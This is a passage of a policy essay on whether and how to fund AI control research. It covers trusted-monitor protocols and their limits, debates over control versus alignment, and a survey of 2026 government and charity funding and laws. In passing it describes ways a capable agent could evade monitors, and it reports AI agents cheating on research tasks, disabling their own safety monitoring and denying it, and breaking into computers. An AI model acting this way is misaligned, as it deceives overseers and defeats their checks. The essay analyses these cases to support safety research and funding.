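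CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical control method developed by the nonprofit Redwood Research. A weaker model that people have reason to trust reads each action a stronger agent proposes. If an action looks suspicious, the system asks the agent for the same step several more times and carries out a harmless version if it gets one. Repeated suspicious versions are evidence against the agent, and a person can investigate.

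This works only while the weaker model can interpret what it reads. A simple monitor would detect a payment from the bakery's agent to an unknown account, but it might miss the same theft if a far more capable agent spread it over 400 ordinary-looking orders. CSET warns that the method could be hard to scale, because it is harder to verify that a more advanced model is trustworthy. Tests of these methods are similarly limited because they rely on attackers of roughly human skill, so they can't show what an agent with better-than-human hacking skills would try.

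The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). He thinks limiting what AI systems can do is most promising for systems short of superintelligence. By the time developers build superintelligence, he expects them to also need a mature science of giving AI safe motivations. Monitoring a model's chain of thought is already becoming less useful, as OpenAI found with Astra.

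But different kinds of control research will probably become outdated at very different rates. Nobody has measured those rates, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Kind of work | What could make it useless | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Training people | They leave the field | A decade or more |
| Institutions, such as rules on who may order a shutdown | Agents use companies or countries outside the rules | Many years, with revisions |
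| Shutdown infrastructure, such as a hosting firm's ability to find and stop an agent's servers | Agents move to other computers | Years for agents that rent servers; little use against copies on household devices |
| Tests | Models complete every task | A year or two for the tasks, longer for the simulated services around them |
| Tools built for one model | The next model | Months |

A security engineer who has spent two years defeating monitors can use the same skills against next year's monitors. General principles also remain useful. The rule that a program should have only the access it needs dates from the 1970s, and CSET still recommends it for AI agents. Tests become outdated faster, as METR and AISI found when new models completed nearly all of the longest tasks in their tests. But old scores keep some value because they are needed to estimate trends.

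Suppose a funder pays for research that people will need in three years. If the research loses 3% of its value a year, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, it will still have 91% of its value by then. If it loses half its value every year, it will have only 12.5%. With a power of 0.5, early research had to keep at least 25% of its value to be cheaper than a rushed programme later, so research that ages this fast would cost more than the rushed programme.

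Obsolescence also matters less if agents become hard to shut down soon. The small replicators that Zhou and Freeman expect in early 2027 would run on models much like today's, so tools built for today's models might still work on them. If the danger is ten years away, few of these tools will still work, but the funder had time to wait. Obsolescence is therefore a good reason not to spend heavily on tools for particular models, but it gives little reason to delay training people or preparing hosting firms.

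### Letting AI do the research later

Even if research stays useful, funding it now may be a mistake if the same work will soon cost a fraction as much. AI agents already do a good deal of research at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

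If the odds of success on the shorter tasks keep rising at that pace, agents will complete about 71% of them by May 2027 and 87% by the end of that year. A research programme started today would still be less than halfway through a 36-month lead time at that point. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Still, researchers told OpenAI they would give up a median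 of 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents, which suggests that the agents do help.

Cheap AI labour would shorten only part of the lead time, however. Of the 36 months, six go to approving the money, three to hiring, 18 to research and nine to installing the result. Suppose that in a year AI can do any remaining research instantly. A funder who waits for it has a safeguard after 30 months (12 of waiting, then 18 for approval, hiring and installation). A funder who starts now has hired a team by month nine, hands the rest of the research to AI in month 12 and has the safeguard by month 21. If the AI takes two years to arrive, the waiting funder finishes in month 42 and the early funder in month 33. The early funder finishes nine months sooner in both cases because approval and hiring are already done when the AI arrives.

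In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which preparations can wait for help from AI. They imagine AI that far surpasses people, but their answer also applies to weaker systems. They would put off searching for new drugs by hand, for example, because AI will soon outdo whatever people find now. They would start now if a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, if the opportunity to solve it will close early, or if the solution involves slow steps such as negotiating treaties and training people.

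They also favour work that makes AI useful sooner, such as collecting good data and writing well-defined questions for it. In control research, that might mean recording how real attacks on monitors happen. A funder could pay for this and for the slow steps now, and leave the long search through possible monitor designs to AI. The cheap-labour objection is a good reason to keep the early programme small, but not to delay all of it.

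### Whether anyone can trust the results

AI has already done impressive safety research on narrow problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on an oversight problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

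The success was less general than those scores suggest. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.

Anthropic's next experiment gave automated researchers ten known AI failings to fix, such as deception and flattery. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares their methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and spent up to eight hours each. On deception, the AI methods closed on average 85% of the gap to a perfect score, and the human proposals closed 20%. The AI had an advantage in this comparison because it could test and revise more than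 150 attempts in one run, while the people could not revise theirs.

Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models.

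These problems all came with a score that a computer could calculate, but much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a fuzzy task, and human judgement about it may be systematically wrong. An AI trained to do research that wins human approval would then tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice, even if it intended no harm.

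Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that makes all three fail, the chance of missing the model is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, so a reader who counted them as separate evidence would be far too confident.

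Control research should suffer less from this than alignment research. When an attacker gets malicious code past a monitor, the monitor has clearly failed. This makes monitors a good subject for AIs to research, which favours waiting. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have missed something a better attacker would find, or may have held back on purpose.

Supervising AIs that do research is itself a form of control. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. Monitors therefore have to be in place before anyone relies on the AIs' research. This reply succeeds for monitors inside AI companies, but companies have more reason to fund those than any other safeguard, so outside money would probably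 add more elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that the staff time OpenAI could trace to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

### Wentworth's argument that control aims at the wrong danger

John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* would apply even if control methods lasted forever. The essay is about dangers that could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and its two-stage model works as follows:

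1. A company builds early transformative AI, which is about as capable as a person and can speed up research.
2. This AI might scheme against the company, but it is probably too weak to cause a global catastrophe by itself.
3. The company asks it how to align superintelligence.
4. The AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks good at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can check the answer safely, because the real test would be to build a superintelligence.
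5. The company believes that it has a solution, builds superintelligence and loses control of it.

None of the AIs in this scenario are scheming, so a monitor that looks for scheming would find nothing. Wentworth thinks adding more stages doesn't help, because each generation of AI must then solve the alignment problems of the next. Wentworth accepts that early AI might have a 2–20% chance of scheming successfully, but thinks most of the total danger comes later.

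Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that this was a reasonable account of the limits of control, but he was not convinced that it justified giving control less than about 20% of safety research. He argued that an AI that escapes or sabotages research would make every later problem harder, and he counts getting useful work out of a scheming AI as part of control research. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their main disagreement, which was over how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but that neither had argued it out.

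A reader of the essay applied the model to invented numbers, with a 10% risk of catastrophe in the early stage and a 99% risk in the later one. Humanity would then have a 0.9% chance of surviving both. Spending a billion dollars on control to halve the early risk to 5% would raise that chance to 0.95%, while spending a billion on alignment to cut the later risk to 98% would raise it to 1.8%. The gain from alignment is 18 times larger, but the gain from control would still save about four million lives on average, at roughly $250 each. The reader therefore concluded that both deserve billions.

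The factor of 18 depends on the later stage being almost hopeless. If both stages carried a 10% risk and a billion dollars could halve either, control and alignment would be equally valuable. Wentworth's argument is strong for readers who share his pessimism about superintelligence but weak for those who expect alignment to be fairly easy.

Defenders of control also say that stopping an early AI from escaping gives people more time to work on alignment, and that catching an AI misbehaving might persuade governments to be more careful. Critics in the discussion answer that the same controlled AI would speed up superintelligence research as much as alignment research, so alignment would not catch up without a pause. Shlegeris concedes that control isn't a complete plan. The extra time helps only if someone uses it well, so this is at best a partial reply.

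Wentworth's model also leaves out harms short of a global catastrophe. Agents that earn enough to cover their running costs and keep replacing lost copies could do billions of dollars of damage without being superintelligent, as the NotPetya malware did without any AI. People would have released many of these agents on purpose, and shutting down their servers works whether or not they scheme. Wentworth's case could persuade a charity that cares only about human survival to fund something else, but a government responsible for hospitals and payment systems would still have a reason to fund control.

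### Alignment, resilience or a halt

The obvious alternative for a funder who agrees with Wentworth is alignment research. The case for starting early is at least as strong there as it is for control. Wentworth argues that people must solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why AI may be a poor substitute for human researchers on alignment's fuzziest questions. If a funder can afford only one, the automation argument favours starting with alignment and leaving some of the monitor-building to AI.

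Another alternative is **general resilience**, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. Since nobody can predict the dangers well, they prefer measures that limit damage from many causes, such as better computer security. These measures start to help immediately, so there is no need to forecast when agents will become hard to shut down.

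Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow change is less reassuring about agents that spread by themselves. A business may take five years to adopt an AI system, but a worm can spread without anyone's approval. Slow adoption is more likely to delay the defenders, who have to persuade thousands of firms to install a safeguard. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions, safeguards will take a long time to put in place, so a funder should start sooner.

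Resilience and control also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions, and securing cheap household devices would count as both. Resilience is the better investment for a funder who doubts that self-sustaining agents will ever matter, because it also protects against ordinary criminals. But it can't replace research on problems that only AI agents create, such as how to oversee an agent more capable than the system monitoring it.

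Those who would **stop development** reject the choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Some people in the industry want milder measures. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

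A halt has to come before the dangerous systems do, so its supporters are even less willing to wait than people who fund control. A successful halt would delay both thresholds for agents that need stronger models, which would give control researchers more time. But people would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and some replicators may need little more than those.

Partial restrictions may also achieve less than they seem to. In August, OpenAI tightened security rules for work on Astra after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the training work that was measured, the computing power used on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The rules made work on the riskiest model safer, as intended, but hardly reduced total training. Someone who thinks a complete halt is unlikely therefore needs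 a fallback, and control research is a reasonable one.

### False comfort

All these alternatives assume that control research at least does no harm. Jan Kulveit disputes this in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, an essay from March 2025. He argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going fairly well. If it is going badly, control may prevent medium-sized disasters that would have shocked people into acting, and leave them unprepared for the AI that finally gets past the safeguards. He thinks an early takeover attempt would probably fail and serve as a warning, because the world has many ways of resisting a takeover by a single agent. It is hard to overthrow the Chinese government, for example.

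One reply is that monitors produce warnings too. Looking for misbehaviour is probably a better way to learn about it than leaving it unmonitored and letting some of it succeed. Someone in the discussion of Wentworth's essay also pointed out that the same objection applies to alignment research, since an AI that wants to behave well causes fewer alarming accidents.

The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. Investigators could explain the agents' motives only because OpenAI had kept records of their reasoning. But the early signs in May did not lead OpenAI to pause training, and the break-in did. As Kulveit would expect, people seem to learn more from disasters than from near misses. That doesn't justify allowing disasters, particularly if copies of an agent might survive the first one. Companies should instead publish their near misses so that others can learn from them.

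Safeguards may also lead people to use agents in riskier settings. CSET presents this as a benefit, since control could let national security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure adopt AI that they would otherwise have to avoid. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a serious accident by 80% for each agent in use. If it leads people to use five times as many agents, the expected number of accidents stays the same, and if it leads them to use ten times as many, that number doubles.

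The economist Sam Peltzman argued similarly in 1975 that car safety rules led drivers to take more risks, which cancelled the benefit. Later studies of seat belts have mostly found that any such effect is far too small to cancel it. AI companies are also deploying agents rapidly with the safeguards they have, so better safeguards may not lead them to deploy many more. The worry is more serious for a power station that would have kept agents out without better safeguards. Installing an agent raises its risk of an accident caused by agents from zero, however good the safeguards are. Its operators should ask for evidence from tests in which the attackers are at least as capable as the agent they plan to install.

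## What has been funded, and how money could be committed before a crisis

Much of the money that governments, companies and charities have announced for control and related research has not yet reached researchers. A minister promises it, a legislature approves it, an agency awards it as grants, and a team spends it, and it can stall at any step. Most budgets also combine control with alignment or with the testing of new models, so any total for control alone is a guess.

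### The American plan and AI Forge

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, included a proposal for a research programme on AI control, interpretability (working out why a model does what it does) and robustness against attackers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, was to lead it. The sentence proposing the programme gave no budget. In a response from IAPS, a think tank, the researcher Joe O'Brien welcomed the idea but wanted the programme to cover subjects that industry neglects, such as how agents interact.

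DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models. *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for applicants, justifies public money on the familiar ground that companies underfund these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

DARPA uses "AI control" broadly, for techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent, so some of its control money will pay for what others call alignment. For example, one of its five control challenges is to develop models that recognise the limits of their own competence and stop to ask for help. Another, which fits the narrower meaning of control, is to develop sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. But all five challenges are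 about agents that an operator is running on purpose, and none covers finding and removing copies on other people's computers, which defenders would need to do once agents become hard to shut down.

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), by the programme's manager, offered universities projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million per award for the first round and expects a new call about every six months. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, so a university that proposes control research cannot also propose work on either of the other two subjects in that round. DARPA expects to make several awards a year. If it made six awards of $1.5 million and a third went to control, control research would get $3 million a year.

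By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined AI Forge, but it had no active projects or published results. In October, DARPA's *AI Forge* page still mentioned no awards.

CAISI's money is more certain. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent, the standards agency NIST, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. CAISI would use the increase mainly to test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to study Chinese models, so the increase may do little for control research.

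The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. More than half of that cut comes from dropping local projects that members of Congress had added; excluding those projects, the cut is 28%. NSF, DARPA's partner in AI Forge, would shrink from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. But such requests are a poor guide to what Congress approves. A year earlier, the White House asked for $3.9 billion for NSF, and Congress approved more than twice as much.

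### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has planned further ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that in June 2025 the government assigned AISI £240 million. AISI's parent ministry, DSIT (2025), later divided this into £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030, slightly less than the £66 million it had planned for 2025/26. The ministry said the money was enough to maintain current operations, but warned that actual spending might differ from its plans.

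The plan changed within a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October, for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. If AISI receives it in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. The money was part of a package for AI safety and British technology firms that Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts at more than £700 million. The Treasury gave more to biosecurity (£165 million) than to AISI. Hürriyet Daily News links the package to pressure on governments after the summer's testing incidents, in which agents broke into computers. Yet none of the main security items is specifically for controlling agents.

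AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the Alignment Project, its main grant programme for outside researchers. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 projects with a total of £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. British public money covers only part of this. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the other backers include Anthropic, charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

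The same announcement, in February 2026, promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. AISI also has a smaller Challenge Fund of £5 million, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund covers AI security in general, including misuse by people.

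### Charities and companies

In June 2026 several funders offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists its partners as the charity Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. The fund is only partly private because ARIA is a British public body. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier.

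One of the fund's four subjects is oversight and control, which covers ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they do as a group. Another is systems that let agents prove their identity across platforms. The fund comes closer than AI Forge to addressing agents that no single company runs, although it isn't specifically about agents that resist shutdown. Even if control received half of the money, that would be only $5 million, enough for five of the largest grants.

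The Corrigibility Research Fund is much smaller. It supports alignment research on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, which is a goal close to that of control research. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) offered more than $100,000 in prizes for work done that year. The fund's only manager also planned a grant round of $50,000 to $150,000, according to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. In *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, the manager admits that many of the grantees are newcomers who may not deliver much, but sees bringing outsiders into the field as one of the fund's main purposes. That is a sensible use of a small budget if people's training stays useful for longer than tools do.

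Company spending is harder to measure, because grant announcements don't cover safety staff or the computers they use. Companies also give in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. The credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value, but the offer suggests that companies can be generous when a government has a definite project to support.

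| Programme | Amount | How far the money has got | Part that could go to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | up to $10 million | Approved by Congress | Small; mostly testing |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | Requested | Small; mostly testing |
| AI Forge | up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | No awards listed by October 2026 | One of three subjects |
| AISI's basic budget | £60 million a year to March 2030 | Planned | Not separated |
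| AISI's addition | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Not separated |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Awarded to 60 projects | Not separated |
| Multi-agent fund | up to $10 million | Offered; awards expected in autumn 2026 | One of four subjects |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | over $100,000 in prizes, $50,000–$150,000 in grants | First grantees named | Indirect |

### Safety budgets beside data centres

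Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, these plans total up to $740 billion, or about $84 million an hour.

A generous total for the other side is about $138 million at October's exchange rate. It includes a year of AISI's basic budget, CAISI's $11 million, the whole Alignment Project, the multi-agent fund and $250,000 from the corrigibility fund. The four companies spend that much in an hour and 40 minutes. If AISI received its extra £120 million all at once, the companies would spend the new total in about three and a half hours.

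The comparison is rough. Capital spending pays for buildings and machines that last for years, and Amazon's includes warehouses that have little to do with AI. The safety total leaves out research inside the companies, which may be the largest part, and includes a lot of testing that isn't control research. It also counts twice any money AISI put into the Alignment Project. Nor would anyone expect safety research to cost as much as the infrastructure. The figures can't show how much control research would be enough, but they suggest that a shortage of money in the industry isn't what keeps it small.

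### How long the money takes to arrive

The programmes above can be used to check the six months allowed for approving the money and choosing grantees, the first step of the 36-month lead time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AISI, 2025) set deadlines of 10 September for applications and 19 November for decisions. The government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, three months after the decision deadline and nearly seven months after the launch. Some applicants may have heard before the announcement, but the seven months exclude any time AISI needed to get the budget and find partners before the launch.

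AI Forge has been slower. The Action Plan proposed the programme in July 2025. DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than 15 military and intelligence agencies in January 2026. The agency published the challenges and asked universities for information in June. No project had started thirteen months after the proposal.

| Programme | Proposal or launch | Call to researchers | First grants | First results |
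|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | 30 July 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Projects under ten months old in early December 2026 |
| AI Forge | July 2025 | Request for information, June 2026 | None listed by October 2026 | Due up to 12 months after each award |
| Multi-agent fund | 11 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Expected autumn 2026 | After the awards |

Using the Alignment Project's seven months instead of six raises the lead time to 37 months. If the multi-agent fund makes its awards within five months of its launch, the same calculation gives 35 months. For AI Forge, the first award comes after at least 13 months, and 12 months of research and nine of installation bring the total to at least 34. But a one-year project may produce a demonstration that still needs a second year of work, which would bring the total to at least 46 months.

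A 36-month lead time therefore looks realistic for a new programme, and perhaps a little optimistic for one that several agencies run together. This check is limited because 27 of the 36 months, those allowed for research and installation, are still assumptions, and none of these programmes is old enough to test them. It does show that a faster grant process would help less than one might hope, because a funder who made decisions immediately would still face a lead time of two and a half years.

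Funders can still save time by keeping good proposals ready. The Alignment Project turned down 41 applicants who had already worked with its staff on full proposals. At the average grant size, funding them all would cost about £18 million, or 15% of AISI's extra money. Some presumably did not merit funding, but AISI could ask the best applicants to update their plans in a few weeks, which would be quicker than starting a new competition.

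### Ways to commit money early

A funder who wants to act before a crisis also has to choose a way to commit money that will still work if the danger comes early, late or in an unexpected form.

**Multi-year grants** require the funder to know which people are good and roughly which subjects matter, but not when agents will become hard to shut down. They are best suited to training researchers, because a doctorate takes several times as long as one of AI Forge's one-year awards. The risk is that a team keeps improving a monitor for a kind of agent that nobody uses any more. Letting the team change its subject, with a review every two years, would reduce that risk.

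The other risk is that the funder changes its mind. DSIT can move money away from programmes that disappoint, which is sensible for a ministry but unsettling for someone deciding whether to leave a secure job. The timing of payments can also be a problem. Under AI Security Institute rules, the Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. A university can easily cover a month's wages while it waits, but a new nonprofit with no savings may not be able to.

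**Standing test facilities** cost money every year, even when nothing alarming happens, but they can change direction quickly. If the staff, computers and contracts are already in place, a new project can skip the nine months of approval and hiring, which cuts the lead time from 36 months to 27. AISI is the nearest existing example. DSIT reports that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025–26.

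The funder has to guess what kind of environment future agents will work in, though rebuilding a simulated marketplace costs less than hiring a new team. DARPA wants tests that keep changing to stay ahead of the systems they measure. A facility can also fail if companies release new models every few weeks and checking each one leaves no time for research on how to stop the next generation. A separate research budget would protect against this better than a general instruction to do both testing and research.

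**Money released by an agreed test result** appeals to funders who doubt the danger, because they pay only if the evidence arrives. But they have to choose the result, decide who measures it and set it early enough. Approving the money in advance saves at most six months. With task lengths doubling every 4.7 months, that would allow the trigger in the earlier example to rise only from 48-minute tasks to tasks of about two hours, which leading models passed long ago.

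Waiting funds have practical problems too. Public agencies usually have to return money they haven't committed by the end of a budget period, and an unspent £50 million is an obvious target for a finance minister looking for savings. Models may also perform below their ability on the test that triggers the funding, which would keep the money from being released. This form of commitment works better for expanding a programme than for starting one. For example, a small team could start now and have its budget tripled if a test produces an agreed result.

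**Prizes** let a funder describe the result it wants without knowing who can produce it. They suit problems with a clear test of success, such as building a monitor that catches a hidden set of attacks, and cost little if nobody succeeds. But the researchers carry the risk. If a project costs $500,000 and has a 20% chance of winning, the prize must be $2.5 million for the attempt to break even on average. The corrigibility fund's first award, of $40,000, can reward work already under way but cannot pay for a laboratory. If judges have to decide what counts as success, researchers also have to trust them, and in a small field the judges may know most of the entrants.

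A prize also works only if entrants can rely on the funder to pay. In 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered $500,000 for analysis that moved the fund's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% to either 10% or 45%. The criteria were unusually clear, but the Future Fund's money came from FTX, and the fund collapsed with the exchange about two months later. Anyone who had spent those months on an entry could no longer count on the money. A funder can avoid this by placing the prize money with an independent trustee at the start.

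**Duties on developers** need no research budget, since the companies pay. A law might require them to monitor agents for unauthorised copying, or to prove every year that they can shut down all the agents they run. But lawmakers have to know which safeguard to require, and they can hardly require one that hasn't been invented. A duty also applies only to the developers the law covers, so it does little about an open-weight model that someone else runs. If the duty is badly written, companies can satisfy it with paperwork alone.

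### The laws and declarations of 2026

The new American state laws create duties of this kind, but they mostly require disclosure rather than control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a news site, it will require developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

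Reports would help a funder who is waiting for a warning, but only if the law covers the events that would serve as one. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, but Nolan reported that no US law required the company to disclose the takeover.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits could indirectly create a market for control research, because auditors need a way to test whether a company's safeguards work. But if that test takes 36 months to develop, a programme that started when the governor signed the law would finish in mid-2029, after the first audits.

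The international declarations are weaker. Besides shared alerts, signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate", The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will seek support for the compact while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

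None of these laws and declarations provides money for control research. California's law comes closest, with a plan for a public computing cluster that could serve safety researchers among others, but the state has yet to fund it. The Compact is the only one of these texts that governments have not yet negotiated, so they could still add a joint research fund to it. If they agreed on a fund at the end of 2027 and set it up at the same pace as AI Forge, it would have no active projects at the end of 2028.
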